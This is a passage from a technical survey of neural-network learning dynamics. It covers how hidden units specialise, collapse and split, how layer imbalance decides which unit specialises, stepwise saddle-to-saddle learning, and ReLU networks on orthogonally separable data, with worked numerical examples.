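In one example, each training example had 10,000 inputs generated from 100 latent numbers. The teacher and student each had two hidden units with an S-shaped activation, and the student's starting weights were about 0.001 in size. Until about $t=10$, or 100,000 examples, all four student-teacher overlaps in $R$ stayed comparable, although the test error was already falling. One student unit then became strongly correlated with the first teacher unit and the other with the second, while the overlap between the two student units shrank. The solution of the equations closely matched a single training run.

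*Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* finds that when a student trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples with a high level of noise, its units specialise only if the set exceeds a critical size.

The overlap between student units could be shrinking because the units push each other apart, or because each unit independently comes to match its own teacher unit. To distinguish these explanations, we have to look at the separate parts of the gradient.

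### Two ReLU units that collapse and then split

In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest case in which units can specialise. The teacher has two ReLU units whose weight vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, have length 1 and form an angle $\alpha$ of at most 90 degrees. The student also has two ReLU units, with weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$. All output weights are fixed at 1. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, and the student follows gradient flow on the exact average loss, which is equivalent to having unlimited data.

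Write $\bar w_1$ for the direction of $w_1$. Then

$$\frac{d\bar w_1}{dt}=\frac{1}{2\pi\|w_1\|}\,P\Big(\underbrace{(\pi-\theta_1)\,v_1+(\pi-\theta_2)\,v_2}_{\text{pull of the target}}-\underbrace{(\pi-\gamma)\,w_2}_{\text{interaction term}}\Big),$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles in radians from $w_1$ to the two teacher vectors, $\gamma$ is the angle between the student units, and $P$ keeps only the part perpendicular to $w_1$. The unit's own output changes its length and not its direction, so it does not appear.

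The interaction term is proportional to the length of $w_2$, so it is negligible while the units are short. At this stage, a student unit turns towards the bisector, the direction halfway between $v_1$ and $v_2$, even if it starts closer to $v_1$. For example, suppose $\alpha=90$ degrees and a student unit points exactly along $v_1$. The pull of $v_1$ can't turn it any further, but $v_2$ still pulls on it, so the unit turns away from $v_1$. This increases the average product of the target and the unit's output, which for a unit of length 1 is 0.659 along $v_1$ and 0.755 along the bisector.

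Li and colleagues prove this more generally. Suppose a teacher has any number of ReLU units, with the same angle of at most 90 degrees between every pair. The average of the teacher units' directions then correlates more strongly with the target than any other direction, and this best direction is the same for every student unit. If student units responded only to their correlation with the target, they would therefore never divide the teacher's units among themselves.

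For a teacher with two units, this holds up to about 127.5 degrees. At wider angles, the bisector is not even a local optimum. At 180 degrees, the pull of the target reduces to $(\pi-2\theta_1)\,v_1$, which turns each student unit towards the nearer teacher unit. The two teacher units are then never active on the same inputs, and student units can specialise without interacting.

With the angle at 90 degrees or less, both student units are soon close to the bisector, and their lengths $r_1$ and $r_2$ begin to grow. On the bisector itself,

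$$\frac{dr_i}{dt}=r_s-\tfrac12(r_1+r_2),$$

where $r_s=0.755$ if $\alpha=90$ degrees. The total length approaches $2r_s=1.51$, with about half of it in each unit if they started at similar lengths. A single unit would reach 1.51 by itself, so the interaction is already limiting how far each one grows. The loss falls from 0.659 to 0.089 in this stage and then levels off, because the units have reached a saddle, a stationary point that is unstable in some directions.

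Now tilt unit 1 from the bisector towards $v_1$ by a small angle $\varphi$, and unit 2 towards $v_2$ by the same angle. Let both have length $r$. For $\alpha=90$ degrees, the terms in the bracket above have these effects on each unit:

- The target pulls it back towards the bisector with strength $1.92\,\varphi$.
- The interaction term pushes it away from the bisector with strength $2\pi r\varphi$, or $6.28\,r\varphi$.

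At a length of 0.01, the target's pull is about 30 times stronger than the push, so the tilt shrinks. The two balance at a length of 0.31. At the saddle, where $r=0.755$, the push is about 2.5 times stronger than the pull, so the tilt grows and the units separate.

The units thus collapse because of the pull of the target and split because of the interaction term. Without the interaction term, both units would stay on the bisector and grow to a length of 1.51, and their combined output along that direction would be twice as large as it should be. The split depends on this term whenever the angle between the teacher units is 90 degrees or less.

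The units' separation also depends on both of them moving. The matrix of second derivatives that Li and colleagues computed at the saddle implies that a displacement of the two units in opposite directions along $v_1-v_2$ grows at rate $\mu=2\sin(\alpha/2)/(\pi r_s)$. If unit 2 stays fixed at the saddle, a displacement of unit 1 grows at rate $\mu-\tfrac12$. For $\alpha=90$ degrees, these rates are 0.60 and 0.10. For $\alpha=60$ degrees, they are 0.36 and $-0.14$, so a unit that moved alone would return to the bisector. When unit 2 also moves, it leaves an error on the side it left, which draws unit 1 further in the opposite direction.

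Li and colleagues prove that in this setting, from almost every starting point and with initial weights of any size, one student unit converges to $v_1$ and the other to $v_2$. The exceptions, such as two identical units, have zero volume in the space of starting weights. The proof relies on showing that every stationary point at which neither student unit is zero is either the exact solution or a saddle. The guarantee does not extend to every matched pair of ReLU networks. Safran and Shamir showed in *Spurious local minima are common in two-layer ReLU neural networks* (2018) that gradient descent can get stuck when there are more units.

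The theorem gives no time limit. For that, Li and colleagues add conditions on the start. The student units must be very short, have comparable lengths and both lean towards the bisector. They must also lie on opposite sides of it, with a large enough difference between them along $v_1-v_2$. The time until they separate is then

$$\frac1\mu\,\log\frac{r_0^{\,\mu}}{a_0}$$

up to a bounded error, where $r_0$ is the average starting length and $a_0$ is that starting difference. Random Gaussian weights of a small enough size meet these conditions with a fixed probability, which does not approach 1 in high dimensions.

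With $d$ inputs, two random vectors typically differ along any one direction by about $1/\sqrt d$ of their length. More inputs therefore make the units more alike in the direction that matters, so they take longer to separate, by an amount that grows with $\log d$. Simulations from random starts agreed with the formula. The time from separation to the final solution hardly changed with the number of inputs.

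At the end of training, the student units are specialised and functionally separable, since deleting one removes exactly one teacher unit's contribution, but they are still coupled. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular, shifting $w_2$ slightly in a direction perpendicular to both changes the gradient on $w_1$ by a quarter of the shift. The same shift in $w_1$ changes that gradient by half of the shift.

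### Layer imbalance and the choice of specialist

Li and colleagues hold the output weights fixed. When both layers train, the outcome also depends on how each unit's strength is divided between them. Doubling a ReLU unit's output weight and halving its input weights leaves its output unchanged, but it changes the unit's gradient. The quantity

$$\delta_i=a_i^2-\|w_i\|^2$$

measures this imbalance between the layers, and gradient flow keeps it constant throughout training.

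Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, studied its effect in a linear network with two hidden units and one output. Such a task has a single mode, of strength $s$, for which both units compete. Specialisation here means that one unit carries the whole mode while the other stays idle. If the input weights of both units align with the mode early in training, and the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the amount $q_i$ that unit $i$ carries obeys

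$$\frac{dq_i}{dt}=\sqrt{\delta_i^2+4q_i^2}\;(s-q_1-q_2).$$

A balanced unit grows at a rate proportional to $q_i$, so it starts slowly. An imbalanced unit starts growing immediately, at a rate of about $|\delta_i|\,s$. If $s=1$ and both units start at $q=0.001$ with equal imbalances, each ends with half of the mode. If instead unit 1 has an imbalance of 2 and unit 2 has none, unit 1 ends with 99.8% of the mode.

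Jarvis and colleagues calculated whether one unit would finish learning before the other began, for many pairs of imbalances. They considered only units with larger output weights than input weights. A large enough imbalance in the faster unit produced specialisation, and raising the imbalance of the slower unit counteracted this effect. These numerical results depend on the alignment assumption and do not prove that specialisation must occur.

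In a proof for a ReLU network, *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) separates each unit's direction from its coefficient $q_i=a_i\|w_i\|$, which sets the size of the unit's contribution. For a given residual, the coefficient changes at a speed proportional to $\sqrt{\delta_i^2+4q_i^2}$, where $\delta_i$ is the imbalance between the unit's output and input weights, so the sign of the imbalance doesn't affect this speed. The direction turns at a speed proportional to $a_i/\|w_i\|$, so a unit with a large output weight and small input weights turns much faster than one with the opposite imbalance.

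In Wang's main example, the teacher has a single unit, and the student has eight units that start with the same direction and a coefficient of 1/8 each. One student unit has an imbalance of $+32$, with an output weight of about 5.7 and an input vector of length about 0.02. The other seven have an imbalance of $-32$, with these two values swapped. All eight contribute the same output at the start, but given the same residual, the first unit turns about 65,000 times faster. It aligns with the teacher unit and its coefficient approaches 1, while the other seven coefficients fall to zero. If all eight units instead have the same positive imbalance, they remain copies of each other as they align with the teacher unit, and each keeps a coefficient of 1/8. Both student networks end up computing the same function.

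Wang's theorem guarantees the single specialist under these conditions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, and the network follows gradient flow on the exact average loss.
- The teacher has one ReLU unit with a coefficient of 1.
- Two or more student units start as functional duplicates, at most 60 degrees from the teacher's direction but not exactly along it, with coefficients that add up to 1.
- One unit has an imbalance of $+D$ and all the others have $-D$, where $D$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of units.

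Any of the losing units could have learned the teacher's direction if trained alone. Wang also proves that a single student unit converges to the teacher for any fixed imbalance, as long as its coefficient starts positive and it does not start exactly opposite the teacher. Convergence takes time proportional to $1/D$ for an imbalance of $+D$ and proportional to $D$ for $-D$. In the shared network, the fast unit fits the target before the slow ones have turned noticeably. The residual then decays so quickly that the slow units' total turning from then on is at most of order $1/D^2$. As with the competing pathways in linear networks, the unit that fits the target first removes the gradient that the others would have learned from. The slow units still point in the wrong direction, so any output from them is an error, and training removes it by reducing their coefficients.

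If all the units have the same imbalance, positive or negative, they stay identical and converge to the teacher's direction with equal coefficients, so the sign of the imbalance does not produce sharing by itself. The difference between the units' imbalances determines which unit specialises. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, gradually reduces this difference by shrinking every imbalance exponentially towards zero.

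Wang extends the convergence result to gradient descent with small enough steps. A weaker theorem guarantees that the designated unit reaches the teacher first when the student units start as near-duplicates. Neither theorem covers a teacher with several units, but Wang tested that case with two teacher units and eight student units that started in different directions. When the two student units with positive imbalance started near different teacher units, each learned its nearby teacher unit in all 20 runs at every imbalance tested. Giving the positive imbalances to another such pair changed which units specialised. When both units with positive imbalance started nearer the first teacher unit, other student units sometimes kept part of the second. Imbalance determines which units learn quickly, but their starting directions still affect what they learn.

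### Unequal output weights, idle units and forgetting

Differences in the output weights alone can have a similar effect. Jarvis and colleagues trained two student units on a teacher with one unit and varied the starting output weights from equal to completely unequal, with one at zero. They also varied the overall size of the weights in each layer. To score the result, they converted the units' final activity and output weights into shares and computed the entropy of those shares. The entropy is zero when one unit has everything and highest when the shares are equal.

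In simulations by Jarvis and colleagues, the asymmetry of the starting output weights affected specialisation most, for both ReLU and S-shaped activations, though overall weight sizes also mattered. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* had reported that students with S-shaped activations specialise and ReLU students do not. With suitable starting weights, Jarvis and colleagues found the reverse: a ReLU student specialised and an S-shaped one did not. Because these results come from simulations, they show which starting weights favour specialisation but do not guarantee that it will occur.

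They also tried a larger network, a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses images into a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the images from them. Making the starting weights smaller in the encoder's early layers and larger in its last layer improved a standard score for how well separate numbers captured separate properties of the image. The reconstruction error hardly changed. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

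Specialisation can matter even when it doesn't change a student's accuracy, because it leaves idle units available for later tasks. Jarvis and colleagues trained a student on one teacher and then on a second, with a shared hidden layer and separate output weights for each task. They measured forgetting as the loss of performance on the first task. If the student had not specialised, it reused its whole hidden layer for the second task and forgot less when the two tasks were more similar.

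If the student had specialised on the first task, forgetting could instead be worst when the two tasks were moderately similar. An idle unit can learn a very different second task, and a nearly identical one requires little change to the unit already in use. In between, the student tends to reuse that unit and alter it. Even after specialisation, large, unequal starting output weights for the second task could make the student go back to reusing the specialised unit, and forgetting then fell steadily with similarity again.

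Whether a student has specialised also affects how well elastic weight consolidation works. This method for reducing forgetting penalises changes to weights according to their importance for earlier tasks. In a specialised student, it could hold the active unit's weights in place while the idle unit learned the second task. With penalty strengths of 0.01 and 0.0001, the final error was low on both tasks. In an unspecialised student, both units were equally important to the first task, so the penalty could not protect just one of them. A strength of 1 prevented the student from learning the second task, and a strength of 0.000001 let it forget the first.

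## Units that start small and join one at a time

Small starting weights often make a network learn in steps. The loss barely moves for a long time, drops sharply, and then levels off at a lower value. At each drop, another unit or set of units grows from almost nothing to full size. The units that are still small don't affect one another, but each depends on what the large units have already learned.

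### Why the loss has plateaus

Suppose some units have weights of exactly zero and the others have weights at which their gradients are zero. If $s(0)=0$, the gradients of the zero units are also zero, so training stops even if the loss could still be lower. Such a point is usually a saddle. A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ ways of choosing which units are zero, and small initialisation starts it near the saddle where all units are zero.

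A small linear or ReLU unit grows at a rate proportional to its size, so if the weights start at size $\epsilon$, the early stage lasts for a time proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The duration of the drop that follows hardly depends on $\epsilon$.

This pattern is usually called saddle-to-saddle learning. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* that deep linear networks pass near a sequence of saddles, and that at each saddle the network computes a linear map of higher rank than at the last. They supported the conjecture with experiments and a theorem about the passage between the first two saddles.

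### Alternating Gradient Flows

Kunin and colleagues describe stepwise learning with an algorithm called Alternating Gradient Flows, which applies to networks with one hidden layer. It gives each dormant unit a utility, the average product of the unit's output and the residual:

$$U_i=E[(a_i\cdot r(x))\,s(w_i\cdot x)],\qquad r(x)=y(x)-\sum_{j\ \text{active}}a_j\,s(w_j\cdot x).$$

Let $\rho_i$ be the unit's size, meaning the length of the vector that contains both its input and output weights, and let $\bar U_i$ be its utility after rescaling that vector to length 1. The unit turns in the direction that increases $\bar U_i$, while its size obeys

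$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt}=\kappa\,\rho_i^{\,\kappa-1}\,\bar U_i.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the number of weights multiplied together in the unit's output when the weights are small. It is 2 for linear and ReLU units and 3 for units that square their input. With $\kappa=2$, the unit reaches size 1 when

$$2\int_0^t \bar U_i\,dt'=\log\frac{1}{\rho_i(0)}.$$

The first unit to reach this threshold becomes active. The threshold applies to utility accumulated since the start, so a unit with a head start can join before one whose current utility is higher.

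The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with every unit dormant, so that the residual equals the target.
2. Let each dormant unit turn and grow according to its own utility, with the residual fixed, until one reaches its threshold.
3. Make that unit active, and let all the active units minimise the loss together until their gradients vanish.
4. Recompute the residual and return to step 2, keeping the dormant units' current directions and sizes. Stop when no dormant units remain or the loss has reached a local minimum.

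An active unit can become dormant again in step 3 if the joint fit brings its weights back near zero.

### A task with two components

A diagonal linear network, in which each hidden unit receives only one input, is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose the target is $y=2x_1+x_2$, and the inputs have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5. Unit $i$ contributes $\beta_ix_i$ to the output, where $\beta_i$ is the product of the unit's input and output weights. Once a dormant unit has aligned, its size grows exponentially at the rate $|E[r\,x_i]|$, the strength of the correlation between the residual $r$ and the unit's input.

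| Stage | Residual | $E[r\,x_1]$ | $E[r\,x_2]$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units dormant | $2x_1+x_2$ | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Unit 1 active | $x_2-0.5x_1$ | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Both units active | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Times here are in multiples of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, in the limit of very small $\epsilon$. Unit 1 joins at $1/2.5=0.4$ and grows until $\beta_1=2.5$. This is more than its share of the target, because $x_1$ also predicts part of what $x_2$ contributes. By time 0.4, unit 2 has covered 80% of the distance to its threshold on a logarithmic scale. It covers the rest at a rate of 0.75 instead of 2, so it joins at 0.67. Without unit 1, it would have joined at 0.5. When unit 2 joins, $\beta_2$ rises to 1 and $\beta_1$ falls to 2.

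Without the first component in the task, unit 2 would have grown at a rate of 1 and joined at time 1. The first component therefore speeds up unit 2 at first, through the correlation between the inputs. Unit 1 then slows unit 2 down by removing more than the first component from the residual.

With uncorrelated inputs, the units would join at 0.5 and 1, and unit 1 would have no effect on unit 2.

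On the plateau in the correlated example, unit 1 is active and unit 2 is dormant, and influence runs one way, from unit 1 to unit 2. This is consistent with the Hessian test for decoupling, even though the Hessian is symmetric and each unit's gradient is therefore equally sensitive to the other's weights. Both sensitivities are of order $\epsilon$, but so is the dormant unit's whole gradient, so changing the active unit's weights by 10% can change the dormant unit's growth rate by a similar proportion. Changing the dormant unit's weights by 10% alters the active unit's gradient by only about $\epsilon^2$.

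### What is proved for the algorithm

Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, had already worked out the saddles and the times of the jumps between them for these networks, in the limit of vanishing starting weights. Kunin and colleagues prove that their own algorithm produces the same sequence in that limit, but they leave a general proof open.

Fully connected linear networks need a change to the algorithm, because a mode can be spread over many units. Kunin and colleagues replace the units with perpendicular directions in the hidden layer and add one direction at each step. They conjecture that the modified algorithm gives the correct sequence of losses and jump times, and its predictions matched their simulations well. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that when the starting weights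 are tiny, modes activate at about the times given by the exact solution for aligned modes.

Kunin and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a linear transformer, a simplified version of the architecture behind language models. Its units are attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the input, and its task was to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. Each dormant head turns towards the strongest principal component (direction of variation in the inputs) that no active head has captured. Once a head captures a component, that component disappears from the other heads' utility. Principal components are perpendicular, so the active heads don't disturb one another's fit. A head is dormant or active for the same reasons as a hidden unit, but has $\kappa=3$. This makes the turning time comparable to the length of the plateau even when the starting weights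 are tiny, so a calculation that assumes immediate alignment gives only a lower bound on the joining time.

For modular addition with squared activations, the algorithm predicts that the network learns frequencies from strongest to weakest, with a group of units for each. Kunin and colleagues simplify their one-unit rule here by assuming that a whole group activates together. Numerical runs of the algorithm closely followed the actual training.

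Deeper networks are harder to analyse. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, found that deep ReLU networks are biased towards weight matrices of rank one as they leave the first saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof covering all of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. Kunin and colleagues note that real loss curves do not always show visible steps, although many small steps could add up to a smooth curve.

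### ReLU units on perpendicular inputs

Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* that units in a ReLU network with one hidden layer join one at a time when all the training inputs are perpendicular to each other. They present this as the first full characterisation of stepwise learning in a network with nonlinear activations, and say that Kunin and colleagues' account offers intuition but not a rigorous proof for such networks.

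The proof assumes that each unit's input and output weights start equally strong, which means the unit's output weight never changes sign. With perpendicular inputs, a unit that is inactive on a training example stays inactive on it. The starting weights therefore determine which examples each unit can fit, namely those on which it starts active and whose label has the same sign as its output weight.

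When a unit joins, it fits every example on its list that no earlier unit has fitted. The remaining dormant units then turn away from those examples. Suppose there are three examples with labels 2, 2 and 1. Unit A can fit examples 1 and 2, and unit B can fit examples 2 and 3. With time again in multiples of $\log(1/\epsilon)$:

- Unit A grows at the rate $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}/3=0.94$ and joins at 1.06, fitting examples 1 and 2.
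- Unit B first grows at the rate $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}/3=0.75$, which takes it 79% of the way to its threshold by 1.06. Only example 3 remains, so its rate drops to 0.33, and it joins at 1.69.

Unit B ends up specialised to example 3. Trained alone, it would have joined at 1.34 and fitted both examples 2 and 3. Nothing in the data separates example 2 from example 3, so the division comes from the starting weights and the order in which the units join.

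Unlike unit 1 in the diagonal network, unit A doesn't readjust when the next unit joins. In the limit where the starting weights go to zero, fitted units stay fixed for the rest of training. Much of the proof shows that a growing unit doesn't disturb the fit on examples that earlier units have fitted, even if it is still slightly active on them.

Town and colleagues trained six units on 64 examples, and the loss dropped at the times their procedure had predicted without training the network. A new unit typically fits about half of the remaining examples whose labels match its sign, so about $\log n$ steps fit nearly all of $n$ examples. The theorem holds with high probability if the number of units is at least of order $\log n$ but much smaller than an exponential in $n$.

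In much wider networks, some unit is likely to start active on all the positive examples and another on all the negative ones. Boursier and colleagues analysed this case in 2022. Training then takes only two jumps, and the units that fit positive labels evolve independently of those that fit negative labels throughout. With fewer units, several must fit the labels of one sign between them, and the order in which they join affects what each one fits.

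### Effective units

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) count effective units, meaning the number of units a narrower network would need to compute the same function. They do this because a network doesn't always gain a single physical unit when a plateau ends. In their framework, a unit can be a hidden unit, an attention head or a convolutional kernel (a small filter that the network slides across an image).

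Every stationary point of a narrow network corresponds to stationary points of a wider one. Adding a unit with zero weights gives one such point, and copying a unit and dividing its output weight between the two copies gives others. A wider network can therefore stall at the loss of the best one-unit network, even when it has enough units to do better.

Some weight patterns also keep the network effectively narrow while it trains. The zero and identical units described earlier are two examples. ReLU units whose weight vectors point in the same direction are another, because they stay aligned and act as one unit. In a linear network, any linear dependence between units persists. Each pattern defines an invariant manifold, a set of weights that gradient flow never leaves once it starts there. In a saddle-to-saddle step, the network leaves one saddle along a path close to a manifold that allows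 one more effective unit, then approaches a new saddle on that manifold.

Random starting weights don't lie exactly on these manifolds, but Zhang and colleagues identify two mechanisms that bring the network close to them. The two mechanisms lead to different kinds of groups.

In linear networks, the strongest remaining mode grows fastest, and it grows in every unit at once. Each step therefore adds a mode across the whole layer.

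In networks whose units have a quadratic activation, some units grow faster than others. A simple model of this growth is $dv/dt=v^2$. If two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the second is still only 0.002 when the first reaches 1. Under the exponential growth of a linear network, the second would be 0.5 by then. A small initial difference is therefore enough for a single unit to grow while the others stay near zero.

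Zhang and colleagues tested the implications of this difference in simulations. Adding hidden units barely changed the loss curves of linear networks. In linear self-attention, which behaves like the quadratic case, adding heads shortened the plateaus because the largest random starting values were closer together. Making all the relevant singular values equal removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention.

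Small initial weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for learning in steps. Linear networks that started with large weights close to a low-rank manifold still learned in steps, but without an initial plateau. Tanh units with small weights first align along one direction, as student units do before their symmetric plateau. But that alignment doesn't define an invariant manifold once the units become nonlinear, and later training doesn't have to move from saddle to saddle.

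The results about stationary points and manifolds also apply to deep networks. The analysis of how training moves between them covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Alignment, unlocking and racing

Several units can approach the same direction without growing equally large. In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) studied this using ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on two classes with cross-entropy, and described the process with three principles.

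The first is **mutual alignment**. Early in training, each unit's output weights turn to favour whichever class contributes more to its activity. Its input weights turn towards the difference between the two classes' summed inputs, counting only inputs that activate the unit. Units that start in similar directions are active on similar inputs, so they turn towards similar targets. As they turn, the sets of inputs that activate them become more alike, and Pinson argues that the units come to share one target direction.

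**Unlocking** links a unit's direction to its growth. Let $q$ be the product of the lengths of its input and output weight vectors, and let $\delta$ be the angle between its input weights and their target direction. If the errors and $\delta$ change slowly, then

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=g\,q\cos\delta,$$

where $g$ depends on the errors and inputs that the unit receives. Suppose two units in a group have cosines of 0.9 and 0.6 and start at the same size. By the time the better-aligned unit has grown 1,000-fold, the other has grown only 100-fold.

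**Racing** begins when the larger units start to reduce the errors. This lowers $g$ for the whole group, so the smaller units can't catch up, much like the trailing pathways in linear networks. Before then, the units can grow apart without interacting because they started in different directions.

Pinson uses these principles to explain the "lottery ticket" effect. Researchers had found that pruning small weights from a trained network often leaves a much smaller subnetwork that performs nearly as well as the full network when trained alone from its original starting weights. On Pinson's account, the units that survive pruning are those that started closest to useful directions.

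Groups can also learn at different speeds. In an XOR-like task with four clusters of inputs, each at a different distance from the origin, four groups of units aligned at different times and the loss fell in four stages. Pruning the smallest units early in training could therefore remove a slow group before it starts to grow.

To test the account on images, Pinson made a two-class task from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One class contained aeroplanes and cats, and the other contained cars and birds. With 250 hidden units, 200 training images and small starting weights, the units' alignment shortly before the loss fell predicted their final size well. After training, Pinson merged units whose full weight vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999. This left 150 effective units and raised the loss by 0.1%.

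The merging result shows that many units were redundant, but not what effect pruning small units would have or whether the remaining groups are functionally separable. Even after merging, the network had far more distinct directions than the four kinds of image in the task.

The result depended on small initialisation. When the starting weights had a more conventional standard deviation of 0.01, the initial plateau disappeared and merging units affected the loss. Merging also affected the loss when Pinson increased the training set to 2,000 images. In both cases, early alignment still predicted which units would become large, but the exponential growth was less distinct.

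## ReLU networks on separate classes and clusters

When units become active one at a time, how each dormant unit learns depends on what the active units have already fitted. This dependence disappears if the dormant and active units respond to different inputs. ReLU units can reach that state during training because a ReLU passes no gradient on inputs where it is off. Once a unit is off for every input in one class, it learns only from the other classes.

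### Two inputs and two units

Suppose the training set contains two inputs, $e_1=(1,0)$ with a target of $+2$ and $e_2=(0,1)$ with a target of $-1$. A ReLU unit with input weights $(p,q)$ is active on $e_1$ if $p>0$ and on $e_2$ if $q>0$. While it is active on both, its gradient equations under squared loss are

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\tfrac12\,a\,r_1,\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=\tfrac12\,a\,r_2,\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=\tfrac12(r_1p+r_2q),$$

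where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the residuals on the two inputs. If $p$ or $q$ falls to zero, it stops changing and its term drops out of $da/dt$.

With tiny starting weights, $r_1$ is 2 and $r_2$ is $-1$. If the unit's output weight is positive, $p$ grows and $q$ shrinks, so the unit turns towards $e_1$ and away from $e_2$ until it is off on $e_2$. A unit with a negative output weight does the reverse. In this example, each unit starts out more active on the input that it will end up ignoring:

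| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting input weights | $(0.6\epsilon,\,0.8\epsilon)$ | $(0.8\epsilon,\,0.6\epsilon)$ |
| Starting output weight | $+\epsilon$ | $-\epsilon$ |
| Switches off | on $e_2$ at $t=1.13$ | on $e_1$ at $t=0.86$ |
| Input weights at that time | $(2.2\epsilon,\,0)$ | $(0,\,\epsilon)$ |
| Fits half of its target, if $\epsilon=0.001$ | $t=7.6$ | $t=14.7$ |

The times at which the units switch off don't depend on $\epsilon$, while the fitting times grow with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the network's output is still below 0.00001 when the units separate. From then on, the interaction terms between them are exactly zero, so each unit fits its own target independently.

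Before the units separate, the input $e_2$ affects unit A, but unit B hardly affects unit A. Unit A turns away from $e_2$ because that input has a negative target, and it would do so even if it were the only unit in the network. One class of data can therefore shape a unit that ends up specialised to another class, even when the units don't interact.

Linear units would not separate on this data, because for them the target is a single mode, $y=2x_1-x_2$. Both units would turn towards the line through $(2,-1)$ and share it. Unit A at first moves in the same direction as a linear unit would, but the ReLU stops it when $q$ reaches zero.

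Some ReLU units never learn anything useful. A unit with a positive output weight that starts with $p<0$ can only be active on $e_2$. Training switches it off there too, and it then receives no gradient. With random starting directions, this happens to about half of the units.

### Orthogonally separable data

With more inputs, a unit that has switched off could switch back on. Tachet des Combes and colleagues rule this out by assuming that dot products between inputs are positive within a class and zero or negative between classes.

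Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, call such data orthogonally separable. They don't need the further assumption that every unit starts out active on one class only, because they show that small random starting weights are enough to produce this separation. Their theorem assumes the following:

- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and trains by gradient flow on cross-entropy.
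- The starting weights are close to zero, and each unit's output weight equals the length of its input vector in size.
- The positive support examples (those closest to the boundary of the best separator for the positive class) span the whole input space, and so do the negative ones.

The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the weights stay close to zero while their directions change. Each unit moves as if it were climbing or descending the function

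$$G(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i y_i\max(0,\,w\cdot x_i),$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A positive output weight makes it climb and a negative one makes it descend. On orthogonally separable data, $G$ has one local maximum and one local minimum over directions. By some time $T$, every unit that is still active anywhere is therefore on for all the examples of one class and off for all the examples of the other.

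Phuong and Lampert prove that the units then keep this pattern of activity for the rest of training. For a unit $k$ in the positive group,

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=a_k\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\frac{x_i}{1+e^{f(x_i)}},\qquad f(x_i)=\sum_{j\in\text{positive group}}a_j\,w_j\cdot x_i.$$

These equations contain no negative examples and no units from the negative group. After $T$, the network consists of two independent linear networks, plus any units that are off on every example. The groups are exactly decoupled. They are also functionally separable on the training data, because deleting one group doesn't change the outputs on the other class.

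Units within a group still share a residual. They all converge to the max-margin direction for their class, which is the direction of the shortest vector $w$ that satisfies $w\cdot x_i\ge1$ for every example in the class. In principle, one could therefore reduce the trained network to two units.

The theorem holds for almost all such datasets with probability at least $1-1/2^n$, where $n$ is the number of hidden units. This bound is for at least one unit surviving, which doesn't guarantee that both groups exist. If the output weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, each unit has at least a one in four chance of joining the positive group, and the same for the negative group. Both groups then exist with probability at least 88% in a network with 10 units, and at least 99% in one with 20.

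Phuong and Lampert also trained 100 units on 500 examples with 20 inputs each, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent and small starting weights. After training, the first weight matrix had an effective rank of two, and most units had a correlation above 0.9 with the max-margin direction for their class. The groups therefore formed without infinitely small steps or exactly balanced weights. They regard small starting weights and orthogonal separability as crucial.

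The very wide networks trained on perpendicular inputs, described in the previous section, also learn positive and negative labels independently. They use squared loss, so this split by sign isn't specific to cross-entropy. But they need a unit that starts active on every positive example. With 20 positive examples, each unit has about a one in a million chance of this. On orthogonally separable data, a unit only needs to start active on one positive example, because learning that example makes the unit active on the rest.

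### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, each unit has an output vector instead of a single output weight, so the sign of one weight no longer determines which class the unit will learn. Min and colleagues extended the analysis to this case. While the predicted class probabilities are still about equal, the error on an example is positive for its own class and negative for all the others. For three classes, this error vector is proportional to $(2,-1,-1)$ or a reordering of it.

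A unit's output vector then determines which classes attract its input weights, while the input weights determine which examples influence the output vector. Min and colleagues show that each class has a stable outcome in which the input weights point towards the class's average direction and the output vector points along its error vector. Up to small errors, other units don't affect this process.

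Once each unit is active only on inputs from a single class, the loss splits into $K$ separate parts, each with its own weights, despite the softmax.

The guarantee for several classes requires much more than the one for two. Each unit must start out more than twice as aligned, in total, with the examples of one class as with those of all other classes combined. The cosine between its output vector and that class's error vector must also be at least $1-\frac{1}{2(K-1)}$, which is 0.75 for three classes and 0.94 for ten. Random starting weights will rarely satisfy these conditions for every unit, so Min and colleagues suggest starting each unit at a randomly chosen training example and its error vector instead.

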